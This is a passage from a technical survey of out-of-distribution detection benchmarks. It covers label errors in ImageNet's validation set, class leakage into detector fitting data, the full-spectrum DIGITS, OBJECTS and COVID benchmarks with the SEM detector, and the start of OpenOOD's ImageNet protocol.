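Cleaning did not fix a second problem, which does not arise in image classification. A classifier scores every image, but an object detector may draw no box, which leaves nothing to score. In one of the original OOD sets, 59% of the images had no box above the confidence threshold, so the published AUROC and FPR95 were computed from only the other 41%. A model could miss a camel on the road without any penalty. Montoya and colleagues therefore also use the labelled positions of the unknown objects to measure how many the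 system finds, misses and misclassifies as known. In their tests, the models located unknown objects more easily when they resembled known classes, but also misclassified them as known more often.

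## New classes hidden in the known set: errors in ImageNet's validation images and in training data

The known set of a benchmark can contain errors too. Researchers who score detectors on ImageNet almost always use the 50,000 validation images, or a sample of them, as the known set, and they assume that each image shows a trained class. If an image doesn't, a detector that correctly rejects it loses points. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that OOD research has ignored these errors, although other researchers have documented them for years.

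### Relabelling the validation set

ImageNet's images came from web searches for each class name, and crowd workers then checked whether each result matched the name. A worker who knows little about fish will sometimes misjudge whether a photograph shows an electric ray.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new human labels for the validation set and found that recent classifiers had improved much less on these than on the original labels. In a partial relabelling of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that about 5% of the images had no correct ImageNet label.

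ImageNet's latest relabelling, ReImageNet, covers all 50,000 validation images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators, who worked through related classes together and wrote a definition for each class. The annotators then drew a box around every object from an ImageNet class that a person would notice at first glance, using model predictions as a memory aid. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

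Most of these wrong labels don't harm a test of new-class detection. By the paper's counts, 4,150 of the mislabelled images show some other ImageNet class, such as a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". A detector should accept the sidewinder whatever its label. The other 1,886 images, or 3.8% of the set, are a problem because they have no valid ImageNet class.

Even that number depends on how the annotators defined the classes. Volkov and colleagues based their definitions on what the photographs show and preferred renaming a class to discarding its images. For example, WordNet defines "ear, spike" as the grain-bearing part of a cereal plant, but nearly all the pictures show corn. Following WordNet more strictly would assign more of the validation images to new classes. Definitions based on the photographs seem fairer for evaluating detectors, since a classifier learns its classes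 from the photographs.

Annotators who found no ImageNet object could choose "None of ImageNet classes" or "Not sure", and were told to prefer "Not sure" if they had any doubt. Rozumnyi and colleagues counted 2,597 images that ReImageNet had not assigned to any class. This is more than 1,886, probably because the relabelling team was still revisiting its uncertain cases.

### What hidden new classes do to a score

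The 2,597 images make up 5.19% of the validation set. As a worst case, suppose that all of them show new classes, and that a detector ranks every known image above every new one. The 94.81% of the set that is truly known beats every OOD test image. The hidden images are new-class images themselves, so they beat the test images only half the time. By the mixture rule, the perfect detector's reported score is

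$$\text{AUROC} = 0.9481 \times 1 + 0.0519 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 97.4\%.$$

The hidden images also raise FPR95. A perfect detector that accepts every truly known image accepts only 94.81% of the "known" set. To reach 95%, it must accept another 0.19% of the set, which is about 3.7% of the hidden images. If the hidden images score like the OOD test images, the detector also accepts about 3.7% of the test images, and that is its FPR95. Its FPR95 would be zero if hidden images made up 5% or less of the set.

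The hidden images affect an imperfect detector more. If it accepts 30% of new-class images, including the hidden ones, it has to accept about 98.6% of the truly known images to accept 95% of the mixed set. Accepting those last few percent of known images can mean accepting many more new-class images, as GRAM's results on ICONIC-444 showed.

### Why "unassigned" does not mean "new class"

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked all 2,597 images while building Fi-ImageNet-1k, a test set of images of new classes taken from the validation set. Two annotators judged each image independently. They had the original label, a description by GPT-5.4 and the results of a reverse image search. They also had two lists of known classes to rule out. One list contained the classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and the other contained the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often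 chosen for images with the same original label.

The two annotators counted an image as new only if they could name what it showed and saw no ImageNet-1K object anywhere in it. When they disagreed, a third joined them, and if the three could not agree on a verdict, they marked the image as ambiguous. They also marked images as ambiguous if they were corrupted, empty or too degraded to judge.

| ReImageNet's flag | Images | New class | Known class after all | Ambiguous |
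|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of ImageNet classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Not sure | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

A quarter of the unassigned images clearly show a new class, and more than a third show a known one. Even the more definite flag, "None of ImageNet classes", was correct in only 43% of cases.

The table below repeats the AUROC calculation for different counts. The last column applies the formula from Charoenphakdee and colleagues to a detector with a true AUROC of 85%.

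| Images counted as hidden new classes | Share of the validation set | AUROC of a perfect detector | Reported AUROC when the true one is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,597 unassigned images | 5.19% | 97.4% | 83.2% |
| The 1,886 without a valid class in ReImageNet | 3.77% | 98.1% | 83.7% |
| The 655 verified and 980 ambiguous images | 3.27% | 98.4% | 83.9% |
| The 655 verified images | 1.31% | 99.3% | 84.5% |

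With the verified count of 655 images, a perfect detector loses less than one point. Contamination in the out-of-distribution set has a much larger effect, and the same detector would lose about 30 points because of the known objects in Places. The verified count also barely changes the FPR95 threshold. The best detector on EVA02-L accepts 65% of the 655 images, so it accepts 95% of the mixed set when it accepts about 95.4% of the truly known images.

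The true share could be somewhat higher than 1.31%. The check covered only the images that ReImageNet had left unassigned, so it would miss a new-class image that the annotators had put in a known class. The same research group in Prague also produced both projects, which makes the second check less independent. But the hidden share would have to be several times larger to matter much for AUROC.

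Sets derived from ImageNet have the same problem. ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of every validation image, so the 655 new-class images become 49,125, and a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 131 of them. For sets with newly collected images, Volkov and colleagues estimated the minimum number of wrong labels from images on which two very different models agreed. The minimums were 436 of 10,000 in ImageNet-V2, 456 of 30,000 in ImageNet-R and 2,861 of about 50,900 in ImageNet-Sketch. These counts include labeling errors of any kind, so most of the images may still show a known class.

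### Fi-ImageNet-1k as a test set

The 655 verified images show 522 different things, and 58% of the images are of animals. In 358 of the 655 images, the object is closely related to the class on its original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Other labels are stranger, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky and "electric ray" for a Denison barb, a small striped fish.

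Known and new images here came from the same web searches and went through the same human check. A detector is therefore less likely to succeed by recognising a different camera or style, though Rozumnyi and colleagues accept that some differences in appearance may remain. They used the other 48,365 validation images as the known set, leaving out the ambiguous ones.

The table gives the lowest FPR95 that any of their 21 detectors reached with each of the eight classifiers.

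| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 32.0% | 36.5% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3% | 35.5% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2 | 29.3% | 40.7% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 25.7% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3 | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

Every system accepts most of the new images. EVA02-L has the best AUROC, 84.2%. Twenty-two other classifiers, tested with the same detectors, did no better than DINOv3's 64.4%. The classifiers also differ less from one another, and their ranking changes. DINOv3 is only sixth on ImageNet-OOD but has the lowest error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

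The ranking of detectors also changes. The next table shows FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for some detectors. Relative Mahalanobis++ is relative Mahalanobis distance computed on feature vectors scaled to length one.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| Max-logit | 87.0% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 70.8% |
| ReAct | 96.9% | 78.5% | 71.1% |
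| ASH-S | 86.4% | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| KNN | 91.5% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 70.5% | 64.4% |

Some version of Mahalanobis distance was best on six of the eight classifiers, but the choice of version matters a great deal. The plain version is nearly the best detector on ViT-B and nearly the worst on DINOv3. A detector can also do well on one test set and poorly on another. On EVA02-L, a feature-based score called NECO was the best of the 21 scores on ImageNet-OOD, but on Fi-ImageNet-1k it accepted 71.8% of the new images, slightly more than MSP's 70.5%.

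The two measures can also disagree. On EVA02-L, Energy has a better FPR95 than MSP (67.2% against 70.5%) but a clearly worse AUROC (68.9% against 74.4%). With only 655 images, chance can move an FPR95 near 65% by almost four points in either direction, and the top two detectors are usually closer than that. The results therefore show that the test is hard, but not which detector is best.

Models that match images with text did no better when scored using only the known class names. The best result for each of eight such models averaged 77.8%. NegLabel, which adds names of other things, lowered this average to 74.6% with words from WordNet and to 58.6% with GPT-5.4's lists of close relatives. The best single result was about 51%. With the true names of the 522 new things, the average fell to 13.8%. So the image features are mostly enough to tell the new things from the known ones, and the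 hard part is guessing the right names beforehand.

These error rates don't estimate how detectors handle new classes in general, because the set is severely selected and contains only images that people once mistook for a known class. The test may also be unfair to detectors. ImageNet's training images went through the same kind of search and check, so some of them are presumably mislabelled in the same way. If the share were also 1.31%, more than 15,000 training images would show new classes under known labels. A network trained on barbs labelled "electric ray" will accept another barb, and that error is hard to attribute to the detector.

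### A trained class relabelled as new

A detector can also fail because of the data used to fit it. If a benchmark designer calls a class OOD but leaves its images in that data, detectors such as Mahalanobis distance and KNN measure images of that class as close to the data and accept them as in-distribution.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake in a test on scanned documents. The OOD class was "memo", but the transformer network had trained on memos, and the data used to fit the detector also included them. The detector switches off random parts of the network, records how the output changes and computes a Mahalanobis distance from the changes.

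To correct the test, Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the network and refitted the detectors. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

| AUROC | Memos left in | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| KNN | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier trained on the OOD labels | 100.0% | 98.5% |

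The method in the last row only tests whether the network's output contains the information needed to separate the two groups. It is not a usable detector, because it learns from labelled examples of the OOD class.

A leaked class can have an AUROC above or below 50%, although a value of 32.6% makes the detector look as if it works backwards. For any two trained classes, the chance that an image of the first outscores one of the second and the chance of the reverse add up to 100%. If each class took a turn as the supposed OOD class, the average AUROC would therefore be 50%. The AUROC for a single class is below 50% if the class lies near the centre of the training data and above 50% if it lies at the edge. This fits well with Balachandran's experiments on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for five leaked classes on two networks ranges from 25.1% to 75.6% and averages 50.0%.

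Balachandran based a test on the contradiction in the memo results. It flags a benchmark if the linear classifier reaches at least 95% while the better of Mahalanobis distance and KNN stays below 65%, because a network can almost perfectly separate a class it was trained on, whereas a new class that is hard to detect is usually harder to separate even with labels. In a text dataset, for example, posts about Mac hardware were a properly held-out class. The unsupervised detectors did little better than chance on them, but the linear classifier reached only 88.2%, so the test correctly did not flag them.

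To validate the test, Balachandran ran it on 52 cases with known answers, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

- In 20 cases, the OOD class stayed in the data used to fit the detector. The test flagged 18 of them and missed the CIFAR-10 class "cat" on both networks.
- In 20 matched cases, the network and the class were the same, but the detector was fitted without that class. The test flagged none.
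- In 12 cases, the OOD images came from another dataset. The test flagged one, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the new data, where the classes really are very similar.

The matched cases are the most convincing, because only the fitting data changed. The better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class left in the fitting data and between 81% and 100% with it removed. This comparison also takes little compute, since the network doesn't need retraining. It is a better guide than the fixed 65% cutoff, which can miss a class at the edge of the data or wrongly flag a benchmark that is clean but hard.

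The 52 cases share only four trained networks, so the evidence is narrower than their number might suggest. The test also works less well on the memo leak, the case that inspired it. It flagged the leak in only two of five runs when applied to the document network's ordinary features. It detected the leak reliably only on the perturbation measurements, where the quick comparison gave false alarms for three of five CIFAR-10 classes. The safest protocol is still to delete the class from the training data, retrain the network and fit the detector only on the remaining classes.

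Balachandran found no sign of the leak in 24 common pairings of small image datasets, apart from the same false alarm. The audit did not include ImageNet. The mistake should be rare when the OOD images come from a separate collection. It is more likely when someone splits one dataset into known and new classes but uses a network trained on all the classes.

### Wrong labels in the training set

Training labels can be wrong even when the designer has split the classes correctly. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2024) examined whether OOD detectors are robust to such label noise. Two kinds of wrong label should have different effects.

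Suppose some beagles in the training set are labeled "basset". Both are known classes, so the error adds no new class. But a network trained on these contradictory labels tends to spread its probability over both classes, which lowers MSP on ordinary beagles. The mislabeled beagles also shift the average feature vector of the basset class and widen the spread that Mahalanobis distance uses. KNN doesn't use the labels directly, but the features it compares come from a network trained on them.

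If instead some foxes have the label "husky", the network learns to treat foxes as a known class, and any of these detectors may accept them. A clean test set would show this failure, but a better scoring formula couldn't easily fix it, because the fault is in the training data.

ReImageNet's error rates may not apply to ImageNet's training set. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation images, make no claims about the training images and note that the two sets differ in content. The figure of 15,000 hidden training images is therefore a guess.

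### New classes that the network has already seen

Pretraining may inflate scores by showing a network the "new" classes with their correct labels, as training on ImageNet-21K does for the classes in ImageNet-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues see the same problem in benchmarks of bird species, aircraft and cars, which are often too small to train a network without first training it on ImageNet.

Bitterwolf and colleagues examined whether networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better on NINCO mainly because they had already seen its classes. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 55 overlap with ImageNet-21K and nine do not, so the improvement should then be larger on the 55. The researchers noticed no substantial difference between the two groups in how performance changed.

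Their results include seven architectures both with ImageNet-21K pretraining and without any pretraining. The table shows the average number of points by which pretraining lowered the FPR95 across the seven.

| Reduction in FPR95 from pretraining | 55 classes in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes outside it |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |
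| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 13.3 points | 13.9 points |

MSP gained more on the overlapping classes with all seven architectures, as one would expect if exposure helped. Mahalanobis distance gained more on the other classes with six of them, and relative Mahalanobis distance gained about equally on both. So exposure doesn't explain the general benefit of pretraining, though it may explain part of MSP's. Bitterwolf and colleagues also caution that the groups differ in difficulty. With only nine classes in one group, one unusual class can move that group's average by several points.

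This result doesn't show that ImageNet-OOD is unaffected, because pretraining on ImageNet-21K probably included ImageNet-OOD's pictures as well as its classes, whereas most of NINCO's pictures were not in the pretraining data.

More pretraining data does not always improve detection, either. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that an EfficientNet trained using JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, and vision transformers initialized from CLIP were surprisingly poor at detection, although they were among the most accurate classifiers in the survey.

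On Fi-ImageNet-1k, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the best FPR95 for all seven architectures, by 4.7 points on average. Rozumnyi and colleagues also compared CLIP-based classifiers with and without an extra round of training on ImageNet-12K, which has labels for many more classes than ImageNet-1K. The extra round lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points but raised accuracy by at most 0.6. The additional classes may have improved the network's features in general, or included some of the things the test counts as new. Splitting the 522 new things by whether they appear in ImageNet-12K, as was done for NINCO with ImageNet-21K, would help distinguish these explanations.

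## The first full-spectrum benchmarks: counting shifted images of known classes as known

In the standard setting, the known set contains no restyled images of the trained classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the full-spectrum setting, which counts such images as known. They wrote that earlier benchmarks either left these images out or treated them as OOD, although a classifier is supposed to work beyond its training distribution.

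The first full-spectrum benchmarks sort test images into training ID (from the same source as the training set), covariate-shifted ID (csID, shifted images of known classes), near-OOD and far-OOD. A detector should accept only the training ID and csID images.

### DIGITS, OBJECTS and COVID

| | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | MNIST, handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, tiny photographs of animals and vehicles | BIMCV, chest X-rays from the Valencia region |
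| csID | USPS, SVHN | CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-10 | X-rays from ActMed and Hannover |
| Near-OOD | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | CT scans, bone X-rays |
| Far-OOD | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, Places | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, CIFAR-100-C | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Textures, Tiny-ImageNet |
| Network | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |

In DIGITS, the images of known classes are 10,000 MNIST test images, 9,298 scanned digits from USPS and 26,032 photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The new classes include letters in various typefaces (notMNIST) and small greyscale pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST).

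CIFAR-10-C applies digital corruptions to CIFAR-10, as ImageNet-C does to ImageNet. To make ImageNet-10, Yang, Zhou and Liu picked five ImageNet-22K classes for each CIFAR-10 class, such as "floatplane" and "warplane" for "airplane", with 200 test images from each. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, also contains dogs, cats and cars, so the OOD data in OBJECTS includes known classes unless someone removed those images.

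The COVID benchmark imitates a diagnostic system that one hospital trains and others use. The network learns to tell infected from uninfected patients using a pool of 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative X-rays. The csID images are 132 positive X-rays from ActMed and 243 from Hannover.

In these benchmarks, "near" and "far" refer mostly to appearance. FashionMNIST counts as near to MNIST because it has the same kind of background, though clothes are no closer in meaning to digits than lorries are. In OBJECTS, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and a corrupted copy of it is far-OOD, although both have the same classes.

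The 544 COVID CT images in the COVID benchmark are harder to categorize. Yang, Zhou and Liu count them as a new class, but the classifier's two labels are "infected" and "not infected", and one of these is correct for a CT scan of a patient's lungs. By label alone, the scans are csID. Rejecting them is still sensible, since a network that has only seen X-rays is unlikely to be reliable on CT scans, but this requires including the type of scan in the definition of a known class.

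### Adding the shifted digits

DIGITS is the only one of the three benchmarks for which the paper gives results both with and without csID images. The first two columns of results below show the AUROC against notMNIST. The last column shows the AUROC on the USPS and SVHN images alone, calculated from the pooling rule by assuming that all the known images went into one pool.

| AUROC against notMNIST | MNIST only | With USPS and SVHN | USPS and SVHN alone (implied) |
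|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.77% | 32.54% | 16.6% |
| ODIN | 89.85% | 29.04% | 11.8% |
| SEM | 99.50% | 96.74% | 96.0% |

Yang, Zhou and Liu designed the SEM detector for this setting. MSP and ODIN usually score a printed letter as more likely to belong to a known class than a real digit from USPS or SVHN. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, MSP accepted 43% of the letters in the standard test and 99.97% in the full-spectrum test. ODIN did no better, even though its settings were tuned on 1,000 notMNIST images.

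The paper's table of standard results probably has the headings for energy and Mahalanobis distance swapped. Its header puts Mahalanobis distance first, but its caption and the table of full-spectrum results put energy first. MSP and ODIN, which use logits as energy does, also score about 89% on notMNIST in the standard table, close to the 88.44% printed under Mahalanobis distance. With the headings corrected, energy falls from 88.44% in the standard results to 25.49% in the full-spectrum results, and Mahalanobis distance falls from 99.67% to 79.10%. If the printed headings are right, energy loses 74 points instead of 63, and Mahalanobis distance loses 9 instead of 21.

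USPS and SVHN make up 78% of the known images, and SVHN alone makes up 57%, so the pooled figure mostly measures how a detector treats SVHN's house numbers. If MNIST had supplied half of the known images, MSP would have reached about 53% with the same network and scores, which is still very poor.

### Passing the old test with image statistics

Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried a score that measures only how closely an image's style matches MNIST's. It uses the average and the spread of the values in each channel of the network's first layer. These numbers reflect brightness, contrast and simple texture, but not where anything is in the image.

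In the standard test, this score reached an AUROC of 99.79% on notMNIST, higher than any of the ordinary detectors, and 99.94% on FashionMNIST. (The paper reports a near-OOD mean of 99.78%, which can't be the average of those two numbers.) Its AUROC was at least 99.91% on every far-OOD set.

The style score's result on notMNIST has little to do with recognising classes. notMNIST contains the letters A to J, so roughly a tenth of its images show an I, which in many typefaces has the same shape as a 1. The score accepted only 0.78% of notMNIST, so it must have rejected nearly every I. It was responding to the difference between print and handwriting.

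A detector could therefore pass this test without recognising any digits. This may not hold for every standard benchmark, since MNIST is unusually uniform. On ImageNet-OOD, which was built with more care over the image source, detectors on untrained networks scored about 50%.

The style score performs much worse on the full-spectrum version, but a detector can still benefit from relying on style. With USPS and SVHN counted as known, the style score has an AUROC of 70.3% on near-OOD and 72.6% on far-OOD. The latter is the paper's highest far-OOD result on DIGITS, ahead of SEM's 69.7%. Style remains useful because far-OOD sets such as Textures and CIFAR-10 still look very different from MNIST and USPS.

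### How SEM removes appearance from the score

SEM is meant to respond to the class of an image and ignore its style. Let $x$ stand for the network's features, and suppose that they consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a non-semantic part $x_n$. If the two parts are independent, then

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n),$$

and dividing by $p(x_n)$ leaves only the semantic part:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

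An earlier paper, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), makes the same independence assumption and subtracts the log-likelihood of a separate background model.

Yang, Zhou and Liu estimate $p(x)$ from the features of the network's last layer before the logits. For $p(x_n)$, they use the style statistics just described. The first layer turns an image into $C$ maps, each a grid of $H \times W$ numbers $z_{c,h,w}$, and the statistics are the mean and standard deviation of each map:

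$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left(z_{c,h,w} - \mu_c\right)^2}.$$

The vector $x_n$ lists all of these means and standard deviations.

Both densities then go through the same two steps. A variant of principal component analysis reduces long vectors to 50 dimensions, keeping the directions in which images of the same class vary most. (This seems a better choice for the style term than for the class term.) A Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of $M$ bell-shaped clouds, is then fitted to the training images:

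$$p(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m\, \mathcal{N}(\alpha_m, \beta_m).$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the weight of a cloud, $\alpha_m$ its centre and $\beta_m$ its variance. SEM uses three clouds for the style statistics and one per class for the last-layer features.

SEM is not purely post-hoc, because it includes ten epochs of fine-tuning. Yang, Zhou and Liu distort training images, for example with Mixup, which blends two pictures into one. They then add this term to the usual classification loss:

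$$\mathcal{L}_{src} = \sum_{x'} p(x'_n) - \sum_{x} p(x_n),$$

where $x'$ runs over the distorted images and $x$ over the originals. Reducing this loss makes the style of the original images more typical under the model and the style of the distorted ones less typical. They update the mixture model every epoch and fit a new one at the end.

### Whether style and class are independent

Style and class are related even in MNIST. An 8 takes more ink than a 1, so the two differ in average brightness, and guessing a digit from brightness alone is about twice as accurate as chance. The connection is probably stronger in natural photographs, because ships usually appear with blue water and frogs with green leaves.

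A more serious problem is that the formula is valid only if $x_n$ is part of $x$. SEM takes $x$ from the last layer and $x_n$ from the first, and a well-trained network discards much of the style in between. If the last layer kept none of it, $\log p(x)$ would already equal $\log p(x_s)$. Subtracting $\log p(x_n)$ would then have no style term to cancel and would only raise the scores of images that look unlike the training set.

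Suppose an MNIST digit has $\log p(x) = -10$ and $\log p(x_n) = -5$, for a SEM score of $-5$. A photograph of tree bark has much less familiar features, with $\log p(x) = -40$, and an even less familiar style, with $\log p(x_n) = -60$. Its SEM score is $+20$, so the detector ranks the bark as more in-distribution than the digit.

Something similar seems to happen in the standard DIGITS test, where every known image comes from MNIST. SEM accepts 90.7% of Textures images and 54.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while MSP accepts 2.4% and 7.1%.

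*Resultant* (2024) derives when a subtraction of this kind can help. Let $p_b$ be the background model. The subtraction changes the average score gap between known and new images by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\log p_b(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[\log p_b(x)\right],$$

so it widens the gap only if new images look more typical to the background model than known ones do. In the standard DIGITS test the opposite is true, since MNIST images beat new-class images on $\log p(x_n)$ in more than 99% of pairs. Adding house numbers to the known side lowers the known average, which makes the subtraction less harmful and possibly useful.

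*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats scores that cancel the background, such as SEM, as likelihood-ratio tests, $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, in which the background model approximates the unknown distribution of OOD images. SEM's background model describes what MNIST looks like, so the approximation is reasonable if the new images are letters on a plain background but poor if they are photographs of bark.

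### SEM's gains and failures

The table shows each detector's full-spectrum AUROC, averaged over the OOD sets in each group.

| AUROC | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS, near-OOD | 36.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| DIGITS, far-OOD | 54.9% | 54.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| OBJECTS, near-OOD | 71.6% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| OBJECTS, far-OOD | 72.3% | 67.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
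| COVID, near-OOD | 21.7% | 45.5% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| COVID, far-OOD | 29.7% | 53.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

SEM is clearly ahead on the near-OOD sets of DIGITS and COVID. On notMNIST, it accepts 10.9% of the letters, while Mahalanobis distance accepts 78.8% and MSP and energy accept nearly all of them. SEM's lead on OBJECTS is much smaller. Yang, Zhou and Liu suggest that more complex images force a network to learn more about classes, which leaves less for SEM to correct.

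AUROC and FPR95 rank the detectors differently on the far-OOD sets of OBJECTS. SEM has the best average AUROC of the five detectors in the paper but the worst average FPR95, at 89.9%, while ODIN has the best, at 77.0%. SEM accepts 99.7% of MNIST digits as animals or vehicles. Yang, Zhou and Liu explain this by noting that MNIST and FashionMNIST are black and white, so a detector that reacts to appearance can reject them easily, whereas SEM is designed to ignore appearance.

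On COVID, SEM separates chest X-rays from MNIST perfectly but scores only 52.5% against CIFAR-10, where Mahalanobis distance reaches 77.1%. SEM scores 83.4% against Tiny-ImageNet, which also consists of small colour photographs, so its low score against CIFAR-10 is hard to explain.

Mahalanobis distance's failure on COVID is easier to explain. Against MNIST it has an AUROC of 80.8% and an FPR95 of 100%. This would happen if the detector ranked about a fifth of the known X-rays below every digit and the rest above. The low-ranked X-rays may well be the ones from the other hospitals. If so, this is the kind of mistake that a full-spectrum test should penalise.

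The ablations on DIGITS suggest that the subtraction matters less than the derivation implies. Using $\log p(x)$ alone gives an AUROC of 87.3% on near-OOD, only 1.2 points below full SEM. The subtraction is more useful on far-OOD, where it raises the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%.

Fine-tuning also helps SEM considerably. Without it, SEM scores 83.0% on near-OOD and 56.7% on far-OOD, where Mahalanobis distance does much better. Ten more epochs of ordinary classification training, even without the style term, raise these scores to 86.6% and 64.6%. If the other detectors used the original network, part of SEM's lead comes from extra training that might have helped them too.

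The far-OOD result also depends on the number of Gaussian clouds. The three other combinations in the paper score between 60.2% and 64.9%, all below Mahalanobis distance. So SEM's two-point lead over Mahalanobis distance on the far-OOD sets of DIGITS is weak evidence that SEM is the better method.

### Whether the network can read the house numbers

People can easily recognize the digits in SVHN, so its images are csID by the usual definition. But a network trained only on MNIST misclassifies most of them. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018), networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images classified 28.3% of SVHN correctly, averaged over ten runs. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 27.8% for a plain LeNet in the same setting. A different network in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) reached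 37.2%. Random guessing would get 10%.

*Asymmetric Tri-training* explains why this direction is so hard. SVHN images are in colour and some contain several digits, whereas MNIST images show a single digit, usually in the centre. USPS is much easier, and the same 2018 and 2026 networks correctly classify 78.9% and 76.9% of its images.

Yang, Zhou and Liu trained their LeNet-5 on all 60,000 MNIST images but don't report its accuracy on either csID set. If it was similar to these other networks, it misclassified between 40% and 46% of the images on the known side of DIGITS, mostly house numbers. In that case, MSP's low scores for house numbers are less of a failure than an AUROC of 32.54% suggests, because the network's low confidence in them was mostly justified. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept an image that the classifier will get wrong, and the answer matters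 far more for results on DIGITS than it would on a benchmark with milder shifts.

The same point makes SEM's success on DIGITS harder to interpret. Even if SEM ranked every USPS image above every letter, house numbers would still have to outrank letters in about 94% of comparisons to produce its pooled score. The network probably misreads most house numbers, so correct digit recognition can't explain why SEM accepts them. Blurry, low-contrast photographs may instead produce undistinctive features that fall near the middle of the training data, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

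A network trained only on MNIST images can classify SVHN much better than this. *Bi-Level Optimization* trains on heavily altered copies of those images, with shifted colours, inverted brightness, rotations and missing patches, and reaches 70.1% accuracy on SVHN and 96.0% on USPS. Running the detectors on such a network would show how much of the collapse comes from their scoring formulas and how much from a classifier that misclassifies its test images. Reporting USPS and SVHN results separately would also help, and would need no new training.

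The authors' own software, OpenOOD (2022), no longer uses DIGITS and COVID as full-spectrum tests. Its repository lists csID sets only for the ImageNet benchmarks, and its MNIST and BIMCV versions have none. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the original benchmarks as too small and missing from the repository, and uses the ImageNet version by Zhang and colleagues instead.

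## OpenOOD: a common protocol for standard and full-spectrum tests on ImageNet

OpenOOD applied Yang, Zhou and Liu's full-spectrum setting to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also set a common protocol for the standard test, so that researchers could compare the same detectors' scores in both settings.

### Why the field needed a common test

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test setups in more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. Researchers in open-set recognition, which has the same goal as OOD detection, used separate benchmarks and developed their methods separately. Some researchers also tuned a detector on the same OOD images they later used to test it.

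Version 1 of OpenOOD (2022) put many methods into one software package with fixed test sets. Most of its tests used small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it trained each network only once. Some methods train on example OOD images, known as outliers. In version 1, the outlier classes overlapped with the test classes, so for those methods, detecting "new" classes became ordinary supervised classification.

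Version 1.5 (2023) requires the OOD images for training, validation and testing to come from different classes. It trains each network three times, except on ImageNet-1K, where each result comes from a single network and has no error bar. It also leaves out older test sets such as LSUN-R, whose obvious artefacts make detection trivial. The OpenOOD leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has four tables for the standard setting and two for the full-spectrum setting.

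The two full-spectrum tables cover ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a smaller benchmark that version 1.5 introduced. ImageNet-200 has the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R and uses a ResNet-18, so it needs much less computation. The other 800 ImageNet classes can serve as training outliers, whereas outliers that do not overlap with the test classes are hard to find for ImageNet-1K.

### The ImageNet-1K protocol

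| Role | Source | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID, test | ImageNet validation set | 45,000 |
| Ordinary ID, tuning | ImageNet validation set | 5,000 |
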